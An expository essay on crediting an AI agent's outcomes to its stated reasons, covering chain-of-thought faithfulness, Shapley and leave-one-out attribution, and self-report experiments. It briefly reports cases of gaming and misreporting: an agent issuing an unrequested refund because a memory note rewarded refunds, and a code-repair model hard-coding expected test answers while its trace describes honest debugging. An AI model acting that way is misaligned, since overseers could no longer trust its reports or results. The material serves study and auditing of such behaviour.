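# Crediting outcomes to the reasons an AI agent gives for its decisions

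## What it means to credit an outcome to a reason

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions, carries them out through software tools, and feeds the results back to the model before it chooses again. Most agents write text before they act, and it often includes reasons. When the action turns out well or badly, the people who run the agent may want to know which reasons deserve the credit or blame. Researchers can compute each reason's share of the credit or blame in several ways, for instance with fixed weights or by removing a reason and seeing what changes. Interpreting these shares is harder, and depends on how language models produce text and on a distinction philosophers drew for human action in the 1960s.

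Take an invented case. An agent is looking after the servers of an online shop when requests start to fail. It reads the logs, searches a file of past incidents and checks the recent code changes. Then it writes that it will roll back the latest software release, which means putting the previous version back in service, and it cites three reasons:

- (A) errors rose right after the release;
- (B) the error message matches an earlier incident;
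- (C) the release touched the payment code.

It rolls the release back, and ten minutes later the errors have stopped.

A model's *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before and between its actions. *Stated reasons*, such as A, B and C, are considerations that the model cites in favour of its decision, either in the trace or in a later explanation. The *outcome* here is that the errors stopped, and *credit* is the share of that outcome that someone assigns to one reason. For example, A might get half of the credit, and B and C a quarter each.

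### Two links in one number

"Half of the success goes to A" implies both that A helped cause the decision to roll back and that the rollback helped cause the recovery. Either claim can be false while the other is true.

Suppose the agent's memory holds a note that earlier rollbacks earned high ratings from the staff, and that with this note in its input the agent rolls back regardless of what the logs show. Then A, B and C may all be true, and an engineer might find them persuasive, but the agent would have made the same decision without them. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a customer-service agent, which issues a refund nobody requested when a customer asks for news of a delayed parcel. A stored memory of good scores after past refunds caused the refund. The customer may well be pleased, and a search for errors would find nothing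 because no error occurred.

Suppose instead that A, B and C did drive the decision, but the fault lay in an overloaded database that a technician happened to restart at the same moment, so the recovery was luck. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists chance, redundancy and later correction as ways in which bad reasoning can still end in a correct result. In the paper's example, an agent correctly names the book series *Animorphs*, but only by assuming early on that a phrase came from one of the series' books, which is most of what it had to establish. Bad luck can also spoil the outcome of a sensible decision, for example if a disk fails after a correct rollback.

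A little arithmetic shows how the two claims combine. Let *p* be the probability that the agent rolls back with reason A in its trace, and *p′* the probability without it. Let *u* be the chance of recovery after a rollback and *w* the chance of recovery if the agent does something else. If A can affect the recovery only through this one decision, its presence raises the chance of recovery by

(*p* − *p′*) × (*u* − *w*).

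With *p* = 0.9, *p′* = 0.5, *u* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.3, that comes to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The first factor is zero if the reason didn't affect the decision, and the second is zero if the rollback didn't affect the recovery. The log shows the same recovery in every case, so nobody can work out the product from a single incident's log.

The "if" in that calculation is a real restriction, because a reason that had no influence on one decision can still influence later ones. Yuan and colleagues point out that an agent reuses its reasoning in later steps and stores some of it in memory. Writing C may lead the agent to check the payment records for double charges, and that check may save the shop a good deal of money even if C had no influence on the rollback.

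The calculation concerns the *sentence* in the trace, which is easy to confuse with the *fact* it states when working with a large set of logs. Suppose that over a thousand incidents, rollbacks work more often when errors rose right after a release. That is a useful discovery about servers, and it would hold even if the agent never looked at the timing of errors. A regression of success on the reasons cited would give A a large weight, perhaps correctly, but that weight would not be evidence that A had ever influenced the agent's decisions.

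### Why text before an action need not have caused it

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and adds it to the text. In an agent, the text so far includes a lot that the model did not write. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the surrounding code that builds the model's input, calls the tools, keeps track of the state of the task, and runs the loop of reasoning, acting and observing.

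So when the model writes the rollback command, its input contains the trace and everything before it, including the instructions, the logs and the memory file. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two routes by which information can travel from the prompt to the answer, either through the trace or directly, bypassing it. The note about high ratings could take the direct route, and a reader would still see three respectable reasons followed by a rollback.

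Reading a model's stated reasoning more carefully does little to show whether that reasoning produced the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) demonstrates this with artificial chains of three items, where the second item follows from the first and the third from the second. A model can compute the third item from the second, or directly from the first without using the second. If the chain is consistent, the text is identical either way. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to replace the second item with one that does not fit the first, then check which of them the third item follows.

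*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of what models leave out of their explanations to their architecture. The network works along many pathways at once, while a written explanation is a single line of steps, so the text can present one pathway and omit others that mattered just as much. The pathways also overlap, so one can produce the answer if another fails. When asked for the square root of 144, a model may recall the answer, run a procedure and match the question against similar ones in its training data, in parallel. Barez and colleagues cite a test in which deleting the line "144 = 12 × 12" from the written reasoning left the answer at 12. They concede that most of the evidence about internal pathways comes from smaller models, and they extrapolate to large models from the shared design.

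A trace does help cause the outcome when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing anything down, because the written steps then have to carry intermediate results. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. But choosing a rollback from a handful of standard responses is probably not hard in this sense, and an incident agent could plausibly have settled on it before writing its first reason. The range of problems that models can handle without writing is also growing. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models whose initial training made them better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without a written trace.

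The usual word for the match between a stated explanation and what caused the decision is *faithfulness*. Barez and colleagues break it into four conditions, which are easiest to see on the rollback:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step matters. If someone changes A to "errors did not rise after the release" and the agent rolls back anyway, A was irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The decision rests on the written reasoning, and the reasoning is not a justification for something the agent would have done on other grounds.
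- **Completeness.** The trace leaves out no critical cause, such as the note about ratings. It need not record every internal computation.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning follows proper standards, logical or legal or whatever the task calls for.

Barez and colleagues include soundness among four conditions they call jointly necessary, but they also say it is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. When assigning credit, it is better to treat soundness separately. If the agent rolled back because of a silly inference, an investigator needs a trace that shows that inference.

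### Having a reason and acting because of it

Philosophers have faced the same problem with people. Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, when, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. He started from the observation that someone can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a tax on sugary drinks. The tax would reduce child obesity, which is a reason for a government to introduce it, but the government may introduce it because a few ministers own stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks and stand to profit. Davidson held that the reason for which someone acts is the one that causes the action. On his account, a reason is a pair of mental states, a favourable attitude towards actions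 of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought causation was the only way to pick out the operative reason from the many that a person has. Some philosophers now reject the idea that reasons are mental states and hold that they are facts, or supposed facts, about the world. The distinction between having a reason and acting because of it doesn't depend on who is right, and it can be applied to a language model without assuming that the model has attitudes or beliefs. For a model, having the reason means that a sentence is present in the trace, and acting because of it means that the sentence had an effect on the action.

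Calling something "a good reason" can mean at least three things: that it was true and counted in favour of the action, that it moved the decision, or that it improved the outcome. A reason can be good in one of these senses and not in another. In the encyclopedia's main example, Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. That reason moved him completely, but it was false. In the server case, the agent might have misread the old incident report, so that B was false, but B tipped the decision towards a rollback and the rollback cured the fault. A might have been true and decisive but made the outcome worse, because the old version of the software could not read data that the new one had written. C might have been true and had no effect.

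A reason can be true and still not support the action, because a fact usually favours an action only in combination with other facts. For example, the fact that the release changed the payment code is a reason to undo it if payments are failing, but not if all the failures are in the search page.

### What people want the credit for

One purpose of crediting an outcome to a reason is to teach the agent. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent partly by its use of feedback from the world to adapt how it acts, whether through training or through lessons in a memory file. For this purpose, the question is whether a rise in errors right after a release should make the agent more likely to roll back in future incidents like this one. A single recovery is weak evidence that it should. Answering the question requires many incidents and some idea of what would have happened under a different response.

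It also matters whether the stated reason affected the outcome, because crediting a reason that had no effect teaches the wrong lesson. Jia and colleagues study a case of this kind in code repair, where a model must fix a faulty program and is rewarded in training for passing tests it can see. They target the failure in which the model's "fix" is only a table of the expected answers, while its trace describes honest debugging. The table passes the tests, so training reinforces it, and anyone who credited the pass to the debugging would be crediting text that had no part in the result.

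An audit examines one past decision to find what drove it. The outcome is secondary and may not be considered at all; the refund needed explaining even though the customer was happy. Barez and colleagues argue that responsible deployment requires auditing the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer itself. Qian and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use the outcome. They give the model the agent's history one component at a time (a user message, a thought, a tool result, a memory) and record how much each addition raises the log-probability of the action the agent took. They then test single sentences within the components with the largest gains, both by removing them and by presenting them alone.

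Their trial covered eight trajectories that they had built for it, so it shows how the procedure works more than how reliable it is. The score can also overstate the influence of a stated reason. A thought that ends "so I will roll back the release" makes a rollback almost certain to come next, so it will score high even if the memory note had already determined the decision several steps earlier.

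Assigning responsibility is different again. If the rollback wipes out an hour of customers' orders, the people who might have to answer for it are those who built the agent, deployed it or were supposed to supervise it, and much depends on what they knew and could have checked. Criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, such as intent, according to the law and policy site Just Security. People make a similar allowance in ordinary moral judgement. In another of the Stanford encyclopedia's examples, a host serves guests a cake without knowing that it is poisoned. On one view the act was unjustified, because the poison was a conclusive reason against it, but the host may have an excuse if the ignorance was nobody's fault. Philosophers who tie reasons to what a person knows would instead call the host justified.

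Credit shares do not determine who is to blame. If B gets 60 per cent of the credit for a disastrous rollback, whoever wrote the old incident report does not necessarily deserve 60 per cent of the blame. The report may have been accurate, and the fault may lie with a manager who let the agent act on a matching error message without asking anyone.

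## One decision, three reasons and three ways to divide the credit

How much each reason contributed to the recovery depends on how the agent would have fared without it. Suppose an engineer reruns the server incident many times, lets the agent have only some of its three reasons in each run, and counts how often the errors stop. Reason A was the timing of the errors, B the match with an earlier incident, and C the change to the payment code. If S is the set of reasons the agent has, the *value function* v(S) is the chance that it fixes the fault with exactly those reasons. With three reasons there are eight sets:

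| Reasons the agent has | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.2 |
| A | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.7 |
| B and C | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0.7 |

The numbers are invented, but a case like this could produce them. A rollback fixes the fault 70 per cent of the time, and anything else the agent might do fixes it 20 per cent of the time. With no reasons, or with C alone, the agent never rolls back. With A or B or both, it rolls back in 60 per cent of runs. With A and C it always rolls back, because a release that touched the payment code just before the errors began is a likely cause. Once the agent has A, adding B doesn't change how often it rolls back.

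Together, the three reasons raise the chance of a fix from 0.2 to 0.7, so there is a gain of 0.5 to divide. The errors did stop, which counts as an outcome of 1. Of the other 0.5, 0.2 is the agent's chance of success without any of the reasons, and 0.3 is luck, since a fix was only 70 per cent likely even with all three.

### Three rules

The simplest rule is *linear attribution* by fixed weights. Suppose the agent, when asked, reports that A counted for 30 per cent of its decision, B for 60 and C for 10. Each reason then gets its weight times the gain,

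*w*ᵢ × [v(N) − v(∅)],

where N is the set of all the reasons and ∅ is the empty set. That gives A 0.15, B 0.30 and C 0.05. The shares add up to 0.5 for any weights that add up to 1, however wrong they are, because the calculation ignores the six middle rows of the table. Here B gets the most, although the agent does just as well with A and C alone.

An engineer could instead credit each reason with what it adds on its own, v({i}) − v(∅). A and B then get 0.3 each and C gets nothing. These credits sum to 0.6, which is more than the total to be divided, and they leave out what C adds when combined with A.

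*Counterfactual attribution* starts from the other end, with all the reasons in place, and takes one away. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to such rules, define the *leave-one-out* credit of reason i as

v(N) − v(N without i).

Without A the chance falls from 0.7 to 0.5, without B it stays at 0.7, and without C it falls to 0.5. The credits are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which sum to 0.4.

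The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a third rule in the early 1950s for sharing the proceeds of cooperation among players. Applied to reasons, it works as if the agent received them one at a time in a random order, with each reason credited with the change in v at the moment it arrives. A reason's *Shapley value* is the average of those changes over all possible orders. Three reasons have six orders:

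| Order of arrival | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.25** | **0.15** | **0.10** |

Each row sums to 0.5, so the averages do too. With n reasons, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

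where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of reasons in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the reasons in S arrive before i. For A it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for B alone, 1/6 for C alone and 1/3 for B and C together.

Adding the reasons in any single order also gives credits that sum to the gain, but each reason's credit can depend on the order. The order of the written trace, which may look like the natural one, would give A 0.3, B nothing and C 0.2. If the agent had written B first, B would have had the 0.3 and A nothing. The procedure of Qian and colleagues also depends on order, because it adds the parts of an agent's history one at a time, though it scores the action and not the outcome.

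The rules disagree about the ranking as well as the amounts:

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated weights | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Each reason alone | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Shapley | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

### Separate and joint parts

Apart from the stated weights, the disagreement comes entirely from what A and B do together and what A and C do together. To isolate these joint effects, the engineer can build the value function up from its smallest sets. A alone adds 0.3 to the baseline, B alone adds 0.3, and C alone adds 0. If A and B had separate effects, the two together would reach 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8. They reach only 0.5, so their joint part is −0.3. A and C would reach 0.5 and in fact reach 0.7, so their joint part is +0.2. B and C have no joint part, and nothing is left over for all three. The whole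 table then fits in one line:

v = 0.2 + 0.3 (if A) + 0.3 (if B) − 0.3 (if A and B) + 0.2 (if A and C).

Game theorists call these parts *Harsanyi dividends*, after the economist John Harsanyi. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, give the general formula under its mathematical name, the Möbius transform:

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

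The Shapley value splits each joint part equally among its members. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) recommends this definition to newcomers as the more intuitive one. A gets 0.3 − 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25, B gets 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15, and C gets 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. Leave-one-out gives every joint part in full to each of its members, so A gets 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.2 and B gets 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Measuring each reason alone ignores the joint parts. When all the joint parts are between pairs, as here, the Shapley value is halfway between a reason's effect alone and its effect when added last.

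Splitting the extra 0.2 equally between A and C is a convention. One could argue that most of it belongs to C, because A would have contributed its 0.3 anyway, or to A, because C contributes nothing without it. The eight values of v do not show which split is right, and more runs would not either.

To measure how strongly two reasons interact, researchers use a *pairwise interaction index*. Marichal and Mathonet trace it to Guillermo Owen, who took the quantity

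v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

and averaged it over all sets S that contain neither i nor j. For A and B, S can be empty or contain C. The quantity is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3 when S is empty, and 0.7 − 0.7 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3 when S contains C, so the index is −0.3. It is +0.2 for A and C, and 0 for B and C. A negative index means that the reasons overlap, and a positive one that they help each other.

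Shapley values alone don't show any of this. In a second agent, A might always add 0.25, B 0.15 and C 0.10, whichever other reasons are present. Its Shapley values would be identical to the first agent's, but deleting B would cause a drop of 0.15 for the second agent and no change for the first. Enouen and Liu prove more generally that Shapley values cannot distinguish reasons that reinforce each other from reasons that duplicate each other. Anyone who reports Shapley values for an agent's reasons should also report the interactions between those reasons.

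### When a regression gives the same shares

Regression is the other common form of linear attribution. It looks for a baseline and a fixed amount per reason that together come as close as possible to the observed results, usually by minimising the sum of the squared errors. Fitted to the eight values in the table, with each counted once, it gives

0.225 + 0.25 (if A) + 0.15 (if B) + 0.10 (if C).

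The regression's coefficients are the Shapley values, even though the regression describes the agent poorly. It predicts a 0.625 chance of success with A and B, when the true chance is 0.5, and it is off by the same 0.125 in three other rows.

The match is partly luck. Marichal and Mathonet recall an earlier result by Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman that a regression over all subsets gives each player's *Banzhaf value*, the plain average of what the player adds to every set of the others. For A, the Banzhaf value weights the four sets (none, B, C, B and C) equally, while the Shapley value weights them 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The two averages agree if no joint part involves three or more reasons. A three-way part makes them differ, because the Shapley value gives each member a third of it and the regression gives each a quarter.

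Suppose the three reasons together had reached 0.82 instead of 0.7, with everything else unchanged. The three-way part is then 0.12 and the gain is 0.62. The Shapley values rise by 0.04 each, to 0.29, 0.19 and 0.14, which add up to the gain. The regression coefficients rise by only 0.03 each and sum to 0.59. To get Shapley values from a regression in general, one has to force the coefficients to sum to the gain and weight the subsets in a particular way, as *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016) explains.

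A more serious problem with a regression on real logs is that the subsets don't occur equally often. Marichal and Mathonet work out the coefficients when each player is present with a fixed probability, independently of the others. In the server example, if B appears in 90 per cent of the traces and C in 10 per cent, A's coefficient is 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.05. If those two frequencies are exchanged, it is 0.45. A's apparent importance differs by a factor of nine, even though the agent responds to A in the same way in both sets of logs.

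### Reasons that would each have been enough

Suppose the agent had only reasons A and B, without C. Either one raises the chance of a fix from 0.2 to 0.5, and having both makes no further difference. Leave-one-out gives neither reason any credit for the 0.3 increase, because removing just one of them leaves the chance at 0.5.

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), an essay about credit for charitable work, illustrates the problem with Newton and Leibniz. Both invented calculus at roughly the same time, so if either had never lived, the world would still have had it, and the counterfactual impact of each is zero. Rescaling can't help, since any multiple of zero is still zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit, and it gives A and B 0.15 each. The same problem arises with blame. In another of Sempere's cases, ten people each release a copy of a harmful AI model, and one copy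 would have done all the damage, so leave-one-out assigns no blame to any of them.

Still, zero is correct as a measure of what would change if B alone were missing. An engineer who wants to shorten the agent's trace can delete either A or B without changing the outcome. The two zeros don't justify deleting both, because each was calculated with the other reason still present.

When A and C are the only reasons, leave-one-out errs in the opposite direction and assigns too much credit. The chance is 0.2 with neither reason, 0.5 with only A, 0.2 with only C and 0.7 with both. Leave-one-out therefore gives A 0.5, the entire gain, and C another 0.2, for a total of 140 per cent of the gain. In the extreme case, a group achieves nothing unless every member takes part, so each member's marginal contribution is the whole. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham,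 uses this case to explain why a group cannot give all its members what they add.

Sempere thinks that credits adding up to more than 100 per cent lead people to choose badly. In an example he takes from another writer, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P needs both donations and produces 15 units of good. If they give separately to Q and R, each donation produces 10. Alice and Bob each have a counterfactual impact of 15 if they give to P, because it fails without either of them, and 10 if they give separately. Both therefore prefer P, and they produce 15 units instead of 20. Under Shapley values, each gets credit for 7.5 units from P and 10 from a separate project, so both choose the separate projects.

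Critics have replied with a version of the story in which Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P and can't get it back. Alice can now bring about 15 units by completing P or 10 by funding something else, so she should complete P. A simple use of Shapley values credits her with only 7.5 for completing P and 10 for the alternative, which favours the worse choice. The critics are right about this case. When everything else is fixed, the choice should depend on the difference each action makes, and a total of 140 per cent is harmless because nobody needs to add the differences up. The team that maintains the server agent is often in Alice's position. If the team is deciding whether to keep the search of past incidents that produces B, and the agent will have A and C regardless, the relevant number is B's leave-one-out credit of zero. B's Shapley value of 0.15 would overstate what the search adds.

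### Whether Shapley's axioms are demands of fairness

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. These axioms are plausible as terms for dividing money among people. But reasons have no interests and can't be treated unfairly, so each axiom needs some other justification when the credit is divided among reasons.

*Efficiency* requires the shares to sum to the whole gain, v(N) − v(∅). *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) states it in this form, which allows for a baseline above zero. Partners dividing a profit have to allocate all of it, but credit for reasons can be left partly unassigned, and it may be more honest to leave a joint part that way. Efficiency is useful when an agent's memory keeps running totals, for example, because it prevents ten overlapping reasons from getting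 more credit than one good one. But it also credits the listed reasons with effects they share with unlisted causes. If A influences the agent only because of a stored note praising rollbacks, and the note is not among the players, A gets all the credit for their joint effect.

*Symmetry* requires equal credit for two reasons that add the same amount to every set of the other reasons. This axiom looks most like fairness, and here it means not favouring one reason without evidence. But some evidence may lie outside the value function. The agent may have searched the old incidents only because it had noticed the timing of the errors, in which case B exists because of A. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes the standard axioms as "often too restrictive" for explaining models, and drops symmetry so that causal knowledge can affect the credit. One version averages only over the orders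 in which causes come before their effects. If A must come before B, three orders remain, and the credits become 0.37 for A, 0 for B and 0.13 for C. If B had led to A, the credits would be 0.13 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.07 for C.

The *null player* axiom gives no credit to a reason that adds nothing to any set. It requires credit to be accurate, and is the hardest of the four axioms to reject. It is also weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't apply to B, which adds nothing to A and C but does add something to the empty set. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives an older list of only three axioms, in which a broader efficiency condition already rules out credit for null players.

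*Additivity* applies to outcomes that are sums. If the rollback saves both lost sales and staff time, consistent accounting requires a reason's credit for the total saving to equal its credit for the sales plus its credit for the time. The usual stronger form, linearity, also covers multiples, which helps with the two links described earlier. In the server example, the three reasons together raise the chance of a rollback from 0 to 1, and their Shapley shares of that rise are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A rollback raises the chance of a fix by 0.5, so their shares of the outcome are half as large, at 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. Game theorists have also derived the Shapley value without additivity, from efficiency, symmetry and the condition that a player's share depends only on what that player adds to each set.

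*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that the uniqueness result needs all the axioms. Without symmetry, the null player condition or additivity, other rules also qualify. So the theorem is only as persuasive as its least persuasive axiom, and the case for efficiency and symmetry is fairly weak when the credit is being divided among reasons.

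The axioms also apply to a list of players that someone has already chosen. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one input to a model can change the credit of all the others, even though the model behaves as before. This matters for traces because agents repeat themselves. Suppose the server agent states A twice in different words, and either sentence alone has the full effect of A. The Shapley values are then 0.133 for each version of A, 0.10 for B and 0.133 for C. C now ranks above B only because the agent repeated itself. The Owen value, another of the rules that Naudot and colleagues review, can prevent this, but someone still has to decide which sentences make up one reason. It divides the gain first between groups of players and then within each group, so the two versions of A would share 0.25, and B and C would keep 0.15 and 0.10.

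### Kagan's additive fallacy

Moral philosophers have argued over a similar question, whether a factor must matter by the same amount in every case. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to arguments that assume it must. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives James Rachels's discussion of euthanasia as the best-known example. Rachels compares two men. One drowns his cousin. The other sets out to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Most people find the second man no better than the first. Rachels concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight, in euthanasia or anywhere else. Kagan replied that this follows only if the factors add up. The difference might not matter when both men intend murder, but matter a great deal in a hospital.

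An engineer can make the same mistake with C. Adding C to a run with A raises the chance of a fix from 0.5 to 0.7, but adding it to a run with B leaves the chance at 0.5. An engineer who saw only the second result could wrongly conclude that the payment code is irrelevant. A leave-one-out test is a comparison of this kind, and its result holds for the set of reasons in which the engineer ran it. Extending the result to other sets assumes that the reasons don't interact.

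Brown thinks that Kagan's target is only a naive version of additivity, on which the value of two propositions together is the sum of their separate values. That version is absurd, since "X and X" is just X, so the value of X would have to equal twice itself and everything would be worth zero. It counts the overlap between two parts twice. Brown's corrected version adds to the value of X only the value of the part of Y that does not overlap with it, and he shows that additivity in this sense places almost no restriction on how anyone values a whole state of affairs. Harsanyi dividends do something similar for reasons, because any value function is a sum once the joint parts count as parts. But this doesn't settle how much credit each reason gets, because the −0.3 belongs to A and B as a pair and the sum doesn't determine how to divide it between them.

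Wolfgang Schwarz also defends an additive view of value, though for things that matter in themselves, such as freedom from pain. A, B and C matter instead because they are evidence that a rollback will work, and two pieces of evidence for the same conclusion can easily overlap.

Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, argues that fixed weights can't even describe how reasons determine what someone ought to do. In the model he criticises, each factor scores +1 if present and −1 if absent, and one ought to act if the weighted sum is above zero. This model fails when either of two factors should be enough alone. It needs *w*₁ − *w*₂ > 0 when only the first is present and *w*₂ − *w*₁ > 0 when only the second is, and these can't both hold. If a sum of exactly zero also counts as enough, equal weights solve the problem, but then the model fails for pairs of factors that should be enough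 only together, because one of them alone also scores zero. The server agent has pairs of both kinds, since A and B can replace each other while C needs A. A threshold that changed from case to case would avoid the contradiction, but then the weights alone would no longer determine the decision, so a list of them would not fully account for it.

### Probability or log-odds

Whether two reasons interact can also depend on the scale of measurement. The *log-odds* of an event with probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is zero at even odds and has no upper or lower limit. Log-odds are a natural scale for evidence because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. Researchers often use a closely related scale for models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the output to explain, for a model that picks among several classes, as a *logit*, the raw score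 that the model later converts into a probability.

Suppose an agent is at even odds of rolling back, and each of two reasons adds 2 to the log-odds. The log-odds are 0 with neither reason, 2 with either and 4 with both, so the reasons are additive on this scale. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98. The first reason to arrive raises the probability by 0.38 and the second by 0.10, and the interaction index is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. The index is negative only because a probability can't go above 1, but it makes the reasons seem to overlap heavily. If the same agent starts at log-odds of −4, each reason still adds 2, but the probabilities are 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50. The index is then +0.28, which makes the reasons seem to depend on each other.

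The scale should suit the purpose. The shop's owner loses money in proportion to the probability of failure, so probability is the right scale for dividing the gain. Log-odds may be better for studying how the agent weighs evidence, because they remove the distortion near 0 and 1. The choice barely matters in the server example, because the probabilities all lie between 0.2 and 0.7. The Shapley shares of the gain are 50, 31 and 19 per cent on the log-odds scale, compared with 50, 30 and 20 per cent on the probability scale.

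Some findings hold on every scale that preserves the order of the values. If A, B and both together all give 0.5, adding B to A has no effect, whether the outcome is measured in probability, log-odds or money. On any such scale, C also has no effect alone but has one when combined with A. An investigator can be more confident about these interactions than about one in which the second reason adds somewhat less than the first.

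### What it means to take a reason away

The table of v(S) was given above, but in practice someone has to fill it in by intervening, which means changing what the agent has and running it again. Old logs can't replace these runs, because a reason can correlate with success in them without ever having changed a decision. Kumar and colleagues describe the same distinction for simpler models. A *conditional* value function averages the results of cases where certain inputs have certain values, so it can credit an input that the model never uses if that input is a good proxy for one it does use. An *interventional* value function replaces the missing inputs and measures the effect. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two agree only when the inputs are statistically independent. Reasons in a trace almost never are, because the agent draws them from the same incident and each sentence influences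 the next.

An engineer who intervenes has to decide what "without A" means, and the leave-one-out credit depends on that choice. The engineer could delete the sentence about the timing of the errors but leave the logs in the agent's input. The agent might then notice the timing again and succeed 70 per cent of the time, as before, which would give A a credit of zero. Removing the timing from the logs as well gives the 0.5 in the table and a credit of 0.2. The engineer could also replace A with its opposite, "errors did not rise after the release". Because this is evidence against a rollback, it might lower the chance of success to 0.3, for a credit of 0.4. Deleting the sentence tests the effect of the wording, while removing the timing from the logs tests the effect of the information. Reversing the sentence compares evidence for a rollback with evidence against it, rather than with no evidence.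 The model can also write its own replacement for A, an option that researchers have compared with deletion on mathematics problems.

Edited traces can also be unlike anything the model has seen. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the other two. Changing one input while holding the others fixed creates a case that can't occur, and the model's response to it may reveal little about its normal behaviour. The same problem arises with a trace in which the agent denies any rise in errors and then recommends undoing the release "because of the timing". If the agent hesitates, the contradiction may be the cause, not the loss of A. The empty set is especially awkward because an agent that normally gives reasons may behave strangely when it has none, and every Shapley value depends on v(∅).

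Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method of attribution is "assumption-free", and they want researchers to report what they meant by absence along with the scores. Researchers should also report the number of runs. Estimating one probability near 0.5 to within ±0.05, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 400 runs, so the eight values in the table would take around 3,000. Ten reasons have 1,024 subsets and would take about 400,000 runs, so researchers who apply Shapley values to real agents estimate them from a sample.

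## Models trained to decide by known weights, then asked to report them

The easiest way to divide credit among an agent's reasons is to ask the agent how much each one counted. The server agent's stated weights were misleading, but they were invented for the example, and a real agent might report its weights more accurately. To find out, researchers need an agent whose actual weights they know.

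In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made such agents from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They set up 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. A character's options always differed on the same five measured attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one per attribute. The character preferred the option with the higher weighted sum, with each attribute scaled by its range.

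The experiment then had three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all. The examples contained the options and the choice, but never the weights.
2. They had each model make 50 new choices per character and ran a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the choices from the differences between the options. These fitted weights correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the random ones, so the training had mostly worked. From then on the fitted weights counted as the actual ones.
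3. In separate contexts, they showed the model similar pairs of options and asked how heavily it believed it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without giving its decision. They averaged ten such reports per character.

Each model made its choices and reported its weights in separate contexts, so it couldn't infer the weights from its earlier choices. It couldn't guess them from common sense either, since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. To confirm this, the researchers asked the same questions of the original models, which had not learned the preferences.

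| Reports compared with actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, guessing | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Models trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
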